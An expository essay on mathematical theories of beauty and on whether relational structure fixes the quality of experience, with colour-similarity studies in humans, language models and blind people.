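Douchová shows that no polygon scores higher than the upright square. Birkhoff noticed this too, and warned that such theorems become "a mere game if carried too far". *Uniformity, Variety, and the Beauty of Polygons* examines the theory of the philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who used similar ideas two centuries before Birkhoff. Hutcheson ranked the regular pentagon above the square because he valued variety as well as uniformity.

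Science News' *From the January 9, 1937, issue* (1937) reported that Birkhoff's scores agreed with the emotional judgment of people who looked at the shapes. Psychologists of the 1930s and 1940s tested this by asking volunteers which figures they preferred. According to Douchová, their results usually didn't support the formula. In a 1968 survey of this research, Harold McWhinnie pointed out that the psychologists had measured what people liked, which may differ from what they judged beautiful. That is possible, but it would only remove some of the evidence against the formula, not provide any for it.

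Even a better formula of this kind would have a problem, because it would give an object the same score for everyone. Hanslick observed that harmonies and cadences can become so hackneyed within thirty to fifty years that an original composer can no longer use them. What listeners have already heard changes during that time, even though the notes stay the same.

### Schmidhuber's theory of compression

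The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes beauty depend on what the observer already knows. His theory relies on data compression, which means storing the same information in fewer bits (binary digits). In *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, he defines the beauty *B* of some data *D*, for an observer at time *t*, as the negative of the number of bits *L* that the observer needs to encode it:

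*B*(*D*, *t*) = −*L*(*D*, *t*)

The fewer bits the observer needs, the more beautiful the data. Interest, *I*, is the improvement since the previous moment:

*I*(*D*, *t*) = *B*(*D*, *t*) − *B*(*D*, *t* − 1)

Suppose a listener hears sixteen notes, each of which could be any of four pitches. Each note takes 2 bits, so the tune takes 32. Then the listener notices that the tune is one four-note figure played four times. The figure takes 8 bits, and an instruction to repeat it might take another 4, making 12. Beauty has risen from −32 to −12, so interest at that moment is 20. At the next hearing the tune still takes 12 bits, so its beauty is unchanged and its interest is zero. A random tune would stay at 32 bits and never become interesting.

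Schmidhuber has applied this to artificial agents. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), he describes an agent among red boxes that contain new patterns and blue boxes that contain random noise. If the agent were rewarded for every failed prediction, it could keep opening blue boxes forever. If it is rewarded for *improving* its predictions, it learns to open the red ones.

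In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) uses the same idea to explain some human tastes. He suggests that people store a typical face and encode each new face by how it differs, so faces close to the typical one seem beautiful. He thinks people who have studied Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more because they can find regularities that other listeners miss.

Taken literally, Schmidhuber's definition of beauty makes a blank wall more beautiful than almost any painting. He avoids this by comparing only things of a similar kind, such as two drawings of the same face, and he says that beautiful things can be boring. Interest is closer to aesthetic depth, but it seems to disappear too soon. Someone who knows a line of Dante by heart has nothing left to compress in its words, yet may still enjoy returning to it.

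Schmidhuber can reply that, on his theory, the observer is trying to compress a whole life's experience, not just the poem. A reader who has since moved abroad may find that Dante's line connects memories that had seemed unrelated. This account of why people reread is attractive but hard to test, since Schmidhuber accepts that readers may not know which memories the work has helped to organize. He does propose an experiment in which people learn to predict sequences and report whether their pleasure peaks when they are improving fastest.

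His theory also leaves out much of what people value in art. He deliberately sets aside the beauty a song may have for someone because it recalls a first kiss. And although he calls the agent's reward "fun", it is a number that the agent's program is designed to increase, so the agent can prefer red boxes whether or not it enjoys opening them.

### Taste without rules

Immanuel Kant would have objected to using a formula to prove that something is beautiful. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he imagines someone reading him a poem or taking him to a play that he doesn't like. The person may cite famous critics and show that the work follows all their rules, but Kant says he would cover his ears. He thought calling something beautiful depends on feeling pleasure in it oneself, and that no argument can produce that pleasure.

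Kant thought that taste is more than personal. Someone who calls a rose beautiful expects other people to agree, unlike someone who says that he likes a certain wine. Kant's explanation was that the pleasure comes from a free interplay of imagination and understanding, which all human beings share. He was close to formalism himself, since he thought that the drawing is what matters in a painting and the colours only add charm.

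The British philosopher Frank Sibley made a related point about words in his 1959 article *Aesthetic Concepts*. A figure with four equal sides and four right angles has to be square, but no list of shapes and colours guarantees that something is graceful or delicate. Pale colours and gentle curves may make one vase delicate and another insipid. Such features can sometimes rule a description out. For example, a picture entirely in pale greys and blues can't be garish. But applying the words correctly takes taste, which Sibley saw as an ability to notice qualities such as grace and delicacy.

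Formalists can accept almost all of this. Sibley agreed that a vase is delicate *because* of its curves and colours, and that a small change to them could spoil it. Hanslick said that changing two notes can make an imposing cadence commonplace. If delicacy depends on such features in a definite way, then a function maps the features to the delicacy, even if nobody can state it.

A computer can learn to approximate such a function from examples. Suppose *x* stands for the pixels in a photograph of a vase and *r* for how delicate people say the vase is. A program calculates its own score *g*(*x*; *w*), where *w* is a long list of adjustable numbers, and training changes these numbers to reduce the total error over all the photographs:

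Σ (*g*(*xᵢ*; *w*) − *rᵢ*)²

The subscript *i* numbers the photographs, and the same list *w* applies to all of them. The finished program may score new vases much as people would, but even its makers cannot turn the numbers into a rule about curves and colours.

This is a good answer to Sibley's point about lists, as long as the new vases resemble the old ones. It doesn't answer Kant, who also said that a hundred people praising a poem can't make someone find it beautiful. The program has learned only from people's verdicts, which it predicts without taking pleasure in the vase.

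Making something beautiful doesn't require the ability to judge beauty. Kant's examples of beautiful things include flowers, which can't judge beauty. If beauty is only a matter of form, a program could produce a beautiful vase or melody without taking any pleasure in it, as its audience would. Blind comparisons of human and machine works can test how well programs do this.

### Beauty in mathematics

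Mathematics is a good test for formalism because a proof has no colour or sound, so its beauty can hardly lie in anything but its ideas and how they fit together. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that mathematicians, like painters and poets, make patterns, but make them out of ideas. He thought the best proofs were unexpected, inevitable and economical.

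One of his examples was Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must all be missing from the list. For instance,

2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509

and neither 59 nor 509 was on the list. The same step works for every list, so no list can be complete.

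Hardy also wanted a theorem to be serious, meaning that it connects significant mathematical ideas. He contrasted Euclid's theorem with the fact that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). That fact is short and surprising, but he thought it was of no interest to mathematicians. Brevity alone therefore doesn't explain mathematical beauty. Schmidhuber could reply that Euclid's theorem helps organize a great deal of other mathematics, while the fact about reversals organizes almost none.

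Zeki, Romaya and colleagues (2014), in *The experience of mathematical beauty and its neural correlates*, studied mathematicians' brain activity when they find a formula beautiful. They gave sixteen postgraduate and postdoctoral mathematicians sixty formulas to rate, and later excluded one for medical reasons. About two weeks after the first ratings, the mathematicians viewed each formula for sixteen seconds in a brain scanner and rated it ugly, neutral or beautiful. Afterwards they rated how well they understood each one.

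Counting ugly as −1, neutral as 0 and beautiful as 1, the highest average was 0.87, for Euler's identity:

1 + *e*^(*iπ*) = 0

The lowest-rated formula, at −0.73, was Srinivasa Ramanujan's infinite series for 1/*π*. Understanding and beauty were only moderately correlated (0.41). Of the 333 ratings of formulas that the mathematicians said they understood profoundly, 205 were "beautiful", 97 "neutral" and 31 "ugly".

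After controlling for how well the mathematicians understood the formulas, Zeki and colleagues found that activity in part of the medial orbitofrontal cortex rose with the beauty ratings, though the result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). Earlier studies had linked this region, which lies behind the forehead, to beauty in pictures and music. The region was less active during the formulas than when the screen was blank, so the beautiful formulas reduced its activity less than the others did, but didn't raise it above its resting level. It also responds to other pleasures, such as a favourite drink, so the scans alone can't show that the mathematicians were experiencing beauty.

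Their descriptions of their feelings are more direct evidence. Fourteen answered a questionnaire, and all said beautiful equations gave them pleasure, happiness or satisfaction. Thirteen reported an emotional response, which one described as "a shiver of appreciation", and the other was unsure. The questions were rather leading, but the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that mathematics has nothing to do with felt quality.

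The feeling was in the mathematicians, however, not in the formulas. Zeki and colleagues also showed the formulas to twelve people with little mathematical training, whom they did not scan, and nine said they had no emotional response to beautiful equations. Some still gave a few formulas good ratings, perhaps because they liked how the symbols looked. A follow-up paper, *The Biological Basis of Mathematical Beauty*, calls mathematical beauty the most extreme example of an aesthetic experience that depends on culture and learning. A pocket calculator can handle Euler's identity without any such experience, just as the hand in Galileo's example can tickle a man without feeling a tickle itself.

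## Do relations fix the quality of an experience?

When Galileo and Husserl noticed that mathematics leaves out colour, they were thinking of mathematics that describes physical bodies. A mathematics of experiences could include the look of red as one of its objects, along with numbers for how different red looks from yellow or blue. But a mathematical description specifies only the relations among its objects, not what the objects are. If the relations among one person's experiences matched those among another's, the same description would fit both, even if their experiences felt different.

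### Four hues on a circle

Suppose a viewer sees only four hues, arranged around a circle in the order red, yellow, green, blue. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be the difference in how hues *x* and *y* look, measured as the fewest steps between them on the circle. A second viewer sees green wherever the first sees red and red wherever the first sees green, but sees yellow and blue just as the first does.

| What the first viewer sees | Distance | What the second viewer sees | Distance |
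|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 1 | Green and yellow | 1 |
| Yellow and green | 1 | Yellow and red | 1 |
| Green and blue | 1 | Red and blue | 1 |
| Blue and red | 1 | Blue and green | 1 |
| Red and green | 2 | Green and red | 2 |
| Yellow and blue | 2 | Yellow and blue | 2 |

The distances are the same in every row, so the viewers will agree about which colours look more alike. If *f* pairs each of the first viewer's hues with one of the second's, it is an isomorphism when

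*d*′(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) = *d*(*x*, *y*)

for every two hues. Any statement that mentions only distances is then true of both viewers or of neither. There are 24 ways to pair four hues with four hues, and on this circle eight of them preserve all the distances.

Real colours are less symmetrical. For example, blues can look darker than yellows, as Paßler and Doerig (2024) note in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*. Suppose the description also records lightness, with yellow the lightest hue, blue the darkest, and red and green equal. This rules out every pairing that moves yellow or blue, but red and green can still be swapped. Now suppose that red looks slightly further from yellow than green does, 1.2 steps away instead of 1. A viewer with red and green swapped would rate a tomato and a lemon as 1 step apart when everyone else said 1.2, so the swap would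 be detectable.

However, asymmetry rules out only exchanges among these four hues. Another creature might have four qualities that no human has ever experienced, with exactly the same relations among them. Four rows in a spreadsheet could have those relations too. The description determines red's place in the pattern, but not what occupies it. In mathematical terms, the description fixes its objects only up to isomorphism, and this is the strict sense in which mathematics leaves quality unspecified.

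### Newman's objection

The distances between the four hues measured a specific relation, how different two hues look. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell proposed that people know the structure of the physical world but not the nature of its things or of the relations between them. Newman's objection, which came up earlier with the pebbles on a beach, was that this would leave us knowing almost nothing.

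To a logician, a relation is just a list of which things go with which. Someone could name four coins after the hues and write down "red coin, yellow coin, 1.2" and so on for every pair. The coins would then have the structure of the hues, wherever they lie. Any four objects would work, so to claim that some things have this structure under *some* relation is to claim only that there are four of them.

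In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner argues that the same objection threatens current research on consciousness. Researchers often claim that the structure of experience is a certain mathematical space, but they usually require only that the points of the space are qualities and that the relation between them exists. By Newman's reasoning, we learn only how many qualities there are from this. With humans, an experimenter can avoid the problem by showing two patches of colour and asking how different they look. Kleiner thinks this won't work with animals, which have no suitable language, or with language models, which in his view don't use language as people do.

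His main example of a theory in trouble is integrated information theory, which calculates a complicated structure from the causal connections within a system and identifies that structure with the system's experience. The theory is meant to apply to any system, but its mathematics doesn't specify which part of the structure is, for instance, the look of red.

Kleiner solves this by requiring each relation in the description to correspond to something in the experience itself, such as the felt similarity of two shades. This felt similarity has to remain when the experience changes in a way that preserves the relation, and disappear when the change breaks the relation. The requirement solves the problem with the coins. It also fixes a defect described in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023), that the usual requirements let incompatible structures count as structures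 of the same experience.

Kleiner admits that his test can't distinguish one fully asymmetrical structure from another. In the example of the four hues, once lightness and the extra distance have ruled out every rearrangement, there are none left for further relations to rule out. Real colour experience may well be asymmetrical in this way. The test also assumes that there is an experience to examine, so it can help establish the structure of a person's experience but not whether a machine has any experience.

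### Structuralism about qualities

Structuralists about qualities deny that the description leaves anything out. Paßler and Doerig explain that nobody can describe the experience of blue in isolation, but people can say that blue looks more like purple than orange. On the strongest version of the view, blue is nothing more than its place among the other colours. The creature with four alien qualities would then be impossible, because anything with all of red's relations is red.

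The main argument for this is that the supposed difference would never be detectable. The creature would sort, compare and remember colours as we do, and would have no reason to suspect that its red was unusual. Many people remain unconvinced because, when they look at a tomato, they seem to be aware of a colour and not of a set of comparisons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* objects more broadly that someone could explain all the structure and function of a mind and still sensibly ask why it is conscious.

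Symmetry creates a more technical problem. In the first version of the circle, red and green have the same kind of place, since each is one step from yellow and from blue and two steps from the other. If a quality is only its place, red and green should be the same, yet the viewer sees two hues. The numbers *i* and −*i* raise the same problem, since exchanging them throughout algebra keeps every true equation true. A structuralist can answer that red and green must be two hues because they are two steps apart, and nothing is two steps from itself. That seems right, but the distance between them doesn't determine which one the viewer is looking at. Structuralism is therefore easier to defend if colour experience has no symmetries.

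According to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory, an object's relations to all other objects determine it up to isomorphism. Some structuralists cite the lemma for the idea that these relations characterize the object completely, but it doesn't exclude a different set of qualities related in the same way.

In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) defend integrated information theory. They combine the slogan "all quality is structure" with the idea that each experience has its own structure, independent of any comparison with other experiences. Someone looking at a page, for example, can notice that it feels spread out and that this spread has parts. If Hendren and colleagues are right, two people's experiences of colour could match in every comparison and still differ in inner structure. Their account is least developed for colour,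 however, because people who examine the redness of red can't find any parts in it. Hendren and colleagues suggest using comparisons between colours to investigate what introspection can't reach.

### Matching colours without labels

*Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different groups of people have the same colour structure. The researchers showed pairs drawn from 93 colours to 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, mostly red-green, and asked how different the colours looked. Nobody judged more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled the answers of groups of 128 people and estimated a table of distances between the colours for each group.

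The usual way to compare two such tables is to see how well they correlate, but this assumes from the start that one group's red corresponds to the other's. Kawakita and colleagues removed the labels and had a program find the best match from the distances alone. The method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, in its standard form looks for the matching *Γ* that minimizes

Σ (*Dᵢⱼ* − *D*′*ₖₗ*)² *Γᵢₖ* *Γⱼₗ*

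*Dᵢⱼ* is the difference the first group sees between colours *i* and *j*, *D*′*ₖₗ* is the difference the second group sees between *k* and *l*, and *Γᵢₖ* is how strongly the program matches *i* with *k*. The sum covers every choice of the four colours. It is small when the program matches pairs that look very different to one group with pairs that look very different to the other, and similar pairs with similar pairs.

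On the symmetrical circle of four hues, matching red with yellow and yellow with red makes four of the six distances wrong by one step, for a total squared error of 4 if each pair counts once. Exchanging red and green gives an error of 0, the same as the correct match, so the method can't distinguish the two. If red is 1.2 steps from yellow, exchanging red and green gives an error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The correct match now has the lower error, but slight inaccuracies in people's ratings could easily hide the difference.

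Kawakita and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 random pairs of groups. Afterwards, they restored the labels and counted how often the program ranked the correct colour first, in its top three, or in its top five.

| Groups compared | First choice | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
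| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

In the paper's detailed example, the distances between colours for a typical group and a colour-blind group correlated at 0.66, yet the program's best match was no better than chance. This is probably because reddish and greenish colours lie close together for colour-blind people, although the rest of the structure is similar. The result shows that the two structures differ, but not that every colour looks different to a colour-blind person. The program matches all the colours at once, so a difference among some of them can cause mismatches among the rest.

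The program's success within each group is good evidence that colour structure has few exact symmetries, or none. If red and green could be swapped without changing the distances, the program would have mixed them up about half the time. Its success therefore makes it unlikely that one large group of people sees red where another sees green, at least if red and green keep the same relations to other colours in everyone who sees them.

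The results concern groups, so individuals could still differ in ways that averages hide. The University of Tokyo press release on the research acknowledges this: "we could not say anything about individual differences". Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 judgments from each. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers instead built a separate colour space for each participant from that person's comparisons among 58 colours, and tested it on comparisons they had held back.

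Similarity ratings may reflect what people know about colours as well as how colours look. Someone might rate crimson and scarlet as alike because both are called red. But Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that Japanese children aged 3 to 12 and Chinese children aged 6 to 8 gave judgments with nearly the same structure as those of Japanese adults, although children's use of colour names changes a great deal at these ages. Small differences for certain pairs faded with age. Three-year-olds have already heard plenty of talk about colour, so the study doesn't rule out the influence of language, but it makes it unlikely that the structure comes mainly from colour names.

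### The same test on language models

The same team had already tried this method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023). The researchers gave the models each colour as a HEX code, which specifies how much red, green and blue light a screen should produce (pure red is #FF0000). The models then rated how different each pair of colours was, on the same 0 to 7 scale that people had used.

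A HEX code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour, so a model might simply calculate the distance between codes. The researchers therefore also tested distances in RGB, which uses the same three amounts, and in LAB, which engineers designed to approximate how different two colours look.

| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
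|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 matched the colours far better than LAB did, though its correlation was only a little higher. It must have done more than calculate distances in RGB or LAB, presumably by drawing on what people have written about colours. A version that was given colour patches instead of codes did slightly worse.

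The 91.4 percent match for GPT-4 and the 51 percent match between groups of people don't show that GPT-4 is closer to people than people are to one another. The GPT study averaged the answers of all 426 people, while the other study compared groups of 128, whose averages contain more noise. The more informative comparison is in the last row of the table, where GPT-4 is much closer to a typical viewer than colour-blind people are. If the test measured shared experience directly, GPT-4 would share more of it with typical viewers than colour-blind people do, even though a colour-blind person can see a ripe tomato and few people think GPT-4 sees anything.

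*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines the internal states of newer text-only models and finds that they organize colours compactly and in partly the same way across languages. The arrangement resembles LAB only weakly, and any resemblance is strongest in the middle layers and disappears at the output. This does not necessarily contradict the GPT-4 result, because LAB itself failed to match people's judgments, so a model could differ from LAB and still resemble people.

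Models that process images have more direct information about colour. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes Wickramanayaka and Oizumi's comparison of sixteen networks, in which CLIP, trained on pictures and their captions, seemed to come closest to human judgments. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 360 photographs of rocks. One dimension derived from its ratings correlated at about 0.93 with people's perception of lightness, and another at about 0.80 with their perception of red-green hue.

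These models also show traces of language. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), hues form a closed loop, as they do for people, but those that English speakers call "green" are bunched together. Part of the structure therefore seems to come from how people divide colours into words. Colour names may also partly shape human judgments, though the Kyoto results suggest that they matter less there.

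### Does the same structure mean the same colours?

In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen objects to the conclusion that people with the same colour structure see the same colours. Allen starts from a case like the one Locke described, in which tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another, though both call tomatoes red. Allen adds that language models can produce a colour structure that matches ours, but this doesn't mean they have colour experiences.

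Allen attributes to Tsuchiya, Oizumi and their colleagues the hypothesis that experiences with the same overall structure are identical. In their 2025 article with Kawakita, they argue more cautiously that matching structure is necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences, and they use language models as a warning example. So Allen's objection applies more to strong structuralism, and to some of the press coverage, than to the article.

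Allen is right that a match can't exclude every kind of inversion. But once the structure is known to be asymmetrical, two hues can't simply trade places, as Locke imagined, unless their relations to the other colours change as well. According to the introduction to Allen's essay, if one person sees red differently from another, that person must see every other colour differently too. The ratings don't rule out the possibility that all the qualities differ while the relations stay the same, but it is hard to see why this would happen in two people whose eyes and brains developed in much the same way.

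That argument depends on biology as well as structure. According to Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026), which summarizes a New Scientist report, Brian Wandell of Stanford University has shown that activity in the visual cortex mirrors the pattern of people's similarity judgments. Two people whose judgments match therefore probably make them for similar reasons. GPT-4's judgments match theirs for a different reason, because it learned from text written by people who can see.

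### The dilemma

If the experience of red is fixed entirely by how red relates to other colours, then GPT-4 had at least part of what matters about red, because it reproduced most of those relations from text. Someone who accepts this can't also say that computation with abstract relations never captures the quality of an experience. If relations aren't enough, the ratings alone don't show that two people share an experience of red, however closely they match. Anyone who thinks people do share it must rely on something else, such as their similar bodies.

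Structuralists can try to avoid the first conclusion by saying that the relations must hold between experiences, and that GPT-4 has only numbers. This is reasonable, but it adds a condition that the pattern of 93 colours doesn't contain. If being an experience is a further fact that structure leaves out, structuralists have to give up the strong view. Otherwise, it consists in more structure outside the colour pattern, such as links with attention, memory and action. A functionalist would accept this second answer, which leaves open whether a machine could have those links too.

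Paßler and Doerig propose a condition of this second kind, that a structure in the brain counts only if later processes use it, so that it shapes what the person does. This excludes accidental resemblances, such as the one between the ants' tracks and a sentence about Peano. It could also exclude the structure in the multilingual models' middle layers, if that structure plays no part in the output. The condition is harder to apply to GPT-4, because some internal structure must have produced its ratings, and we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the model uses that structure for anything else.

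Hendren and colleagues locate the relevant structure in the physical causes within a system. They can accept that quality is structure and still deny that similarity ratings reveal enough of it, in people or in machines. They then need independent evidence that their theory has identified the right causal structure.

The second half of the dilemma is less damaging than it first appears. People can still infer from their similar bodies that their experiences are alike, as they do with pain, and a matching structure strengthens that inference by ruling out some ways those experiences might have differed. A language model's match rules out the same differences, but without a similar body there is no such inference for it to strengthen.

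### What would settle it

Experiments could address some parts of the question. Matching individuals would show whether the agreement between groups hides important differences. Infobae reports that Tsuchiya has found "intermediate forms" of colour experience in people whose judgments fall between those of typical and colour-blind viewers, and individual matches would show how common these are. Kawakita and colleagues also suggest collecting comparisons across the senses, such as how similar colours are to musical tones, because each additional relation identifies an experience more precisely. If a symmetry still remained, structuralists would have to explain how people can tell apart two qualities that occupy equivalent places.

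People who are colour-blind in only one eye provide a different kind of test. In the 1950s Clarence Graham and Yun Hsia studied a woman whose colour-blind eye saw blues and yellows that she could match to colours she saw with her normal eye. This counts against the idea that losing the difference between red and green must change the look of every other colour. A structuralist could reply that both eyes served one brain, which still had the full set of relations between colours.

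A before-and-after comparison would be more direct. Suppose a patient's ratings stayed the same after an operation on the visual system, but she said that every colour now looked different. Her comparison is itself a relation between today's red and her memory of yesterday's, so a structuralist would add it to the description. If she noticed nothing, an opponent could say that her memories had changed along with her colours. Experiments of this sort can show that a particular list of relations is incomplete, but not that every possible list would be.

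Researchers could at least find out where the structure in language models comes from and what it does. They could train one model on ordinary text and another on text without colour codes or explicit comparisons of colours, then check whether both arrange the 93 colours as people do. They could also alter the part of a model that places red near orange and see whether its answers about paint, ripe fruit and sunsets change to match. If they did, Paßler and Doerig would have more reason to say the model uses the structure. Someone who thinks quality is more than structure would still want to know whether anything looks red to the model.

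## Can words be understood without the matching experience?

People born blind have never seen red, but they talk about red wine and red faces like everyone else. John Locke doubted that they could know what the word means. He described a studious blind man who announced one day that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. He also thought that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean the feel of the flower. Psychologists can now compare Locke's guess with what blind people know. They have also studied people who have lost control of their movements, and language models, which have no body.

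### Colour words without sight

In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli. By age four she knew that only physical things have colours and that only eyes can perceive them. She also knew that grass is green, milk is white and her dog was golden. When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands instead of her face, so she had connected "look" with the sense she used to explore things.

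Blind adults know more about colour. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked 16 college students who had been blind from birth how similar various colours are. A map of their answers roughly matched Newton's colour wheel, with red near orange and far from green. So these students had learned, without sight, much of the colour structure that GPT-4 reproduced.

This knowledge has a practical limit. *Consensus Paper: Current Perspectives on Abstract Concepts and Future Research Directions* gives the example of a person blind from birth who wants a shirt that matches some trousers. She may know a lot about which colours go together, but she can't tell which shirt is red. In Marconi's terms, she has inferential competence with the word "red" but lacks referential competence.

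### Sorting animals

Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested this kind of knowledge in more detail. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people born blind with 20 sighted people of similar age and education, and with a second sighted group online. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each of the 435 possible pairs, the researchers counted how many people in a group had put both animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' figures.

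They also measured how easily sighted people could describe their piles, using an index that in its usual form is

*D* = Σ *nᵢ*(*nᵢ* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

*N* is the number of descriptions and *nᵢ* is how many of them use description *i*. *D* is the chance that two descriptions picked at random are the same. If eight people out of ten call a pile "white" and two call it "pale", *D* is (56 + 2)/90, or about 0.64.

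| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Blind individuals with sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Sighted individuals with sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Ease of description (*D*) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The top row overstates the agreement because averaging hides individual differences, but the pattern is the same in the second row. Blind people knew a good deal about the shape and skin of animals that few of them can have touched, and much less about their colours. Sighted people reliably grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white animals, but no such group appeared in the blind participants' sorting.

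Colour was also the easiest of the three to put into words. Kim and colleagues argue that blind people should therefore have done best on colour if they had memorized what sighted people told them, but they did worst. Their mistakes suggest that they reasoned from the kind of animal instead. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, 65 percent of sighted people chose the parrot, since the other two have long necks and legs. Among blind people, 63 percent chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind people said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do.

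Reasoning of this kind sometimes works better than looking. More than half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, which follows from sharks being fish, while three quarters of the sighted participants said that they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but the scales are too fine to see easily.

The argument against memorizing has a gap, because something can be easy to say without people often saying it. Two friends watching a swan have no reason to tell each other that it is white. Kim and colleagues considered this possibility but knew of no evidence for it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, basing that conclusion on an analysis that used film and television subtitles. If they are right, the results for colour don't show that blind people make little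 use of descriptions, because the descriptions weren't there to learn from. The mistakes are better evidence against memorizing, because nobody tells blind people that hippos have fur.

### Why polar bears might be black

Knowing an object's colour is different from understanding what colours are and how they come about. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested the two separately in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. According to a summary by Barratt for the British Psychological Society, 20 blind and 19 sighted people answered questions about 54 objects, and only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow.

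The participants also explained why each object has its colour, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that two objects of the same kind would match. The groups gave very similar answers. Both thought that two lemons were more likely to match than two cars, and that two stop signs would match because their colour serves a purpose. As a check, the researchers asked how likely it was that two people would do the same thing with an object. Here the pattern reversed, since people use cars in much the same way but do many different things with a leaf. The blind participants therefore weren't just assuming that natural things are more uniform in every respect.

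Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who said that polar bears are black so that they can absorb heat and stay warm. Their fur is white, though the skin under it is black. But to give that explanation, the participant had to know that dark things absorb heat and that an animal's colour can help it survive. Locke's blind man, who mistook a colour for a sound, lacked this kind of understanding.

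The researchers then described imaginary objects on a remote island, which no participant could have heard of. Blind and sighted people again made similar judgments about which objects would share a colour. This is the best evidence that blind people's knowledge of colour is more than a list of remembered phrases. It doesn't explain how blind people acquire that knowledge, though one of the researchers suggests in Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way as sighted people* (2021) that they pick it up casually from conversation and reading. Nobody knows at what age this happens, or whether blind children learn it later than sighted ones.

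A newer experiment supports the same point with manufactured objects. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects formed 30 pairs with similar shapes, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Both groups estimated more colours for the object in each pair that would benefit from them. A blind participant explained that fairy tales are for children and that colours attract children's attention, while a sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful.

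Blind people seem to learn most of what they know about appearance more through inference than by rote. But they rely on being told some facts. Most know that school buses are yellow, for example, which nobody could work out from what a bus is for.

Their colour words can still refer to the same colours as everyone else's. The participant who called polar bears black was wrong only because her word "black" means what everyone else's does. If she had used it for a texture, she might have been right. As with Putnam's elms and beeches, a speaker can rely on other people to identify what a word refers to.

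### What seeing adds

Brain scans suggest that sighted people store some of their colour knowledge differently from blind people. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with the language system* reviews evidence that thinking of a rose's colour activates parts of the visual cortex that also respond when people see colours. Patients who have forgotten the colours of things often have damage in this area.

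In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Xiaoying Wang and colleagues compared sighted people with people who had been blind from birth or early childhood. A region near the front of the left temporal lobe supported knowledge of objects' colours in both groups. Other regions, including visual areas that handle colour, did so only in sighted people. Wang and colleagues concluded that the brain has two forms of colour knowledge, one from the senses and one from language and reasoning.

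The two forms may depend on each other in ways researchers haven't yet worked out. The title of the paper on the visual cortex makes the strong claim that object knowledge there needs a link with language. But Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024) report in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* that monkeys also represent the colours of objects, so language can't be necessary for this in every brain.

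A different location in the brain doesn't prove a difference in meaning, because people might store the same fact in two places. Behaviour gives more direct evidence that seeing adds something. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age think of red as heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* mentions an earlier study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables correctly but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups, so knowing that a strawberry is red mattered little to how they thought about strawberries.

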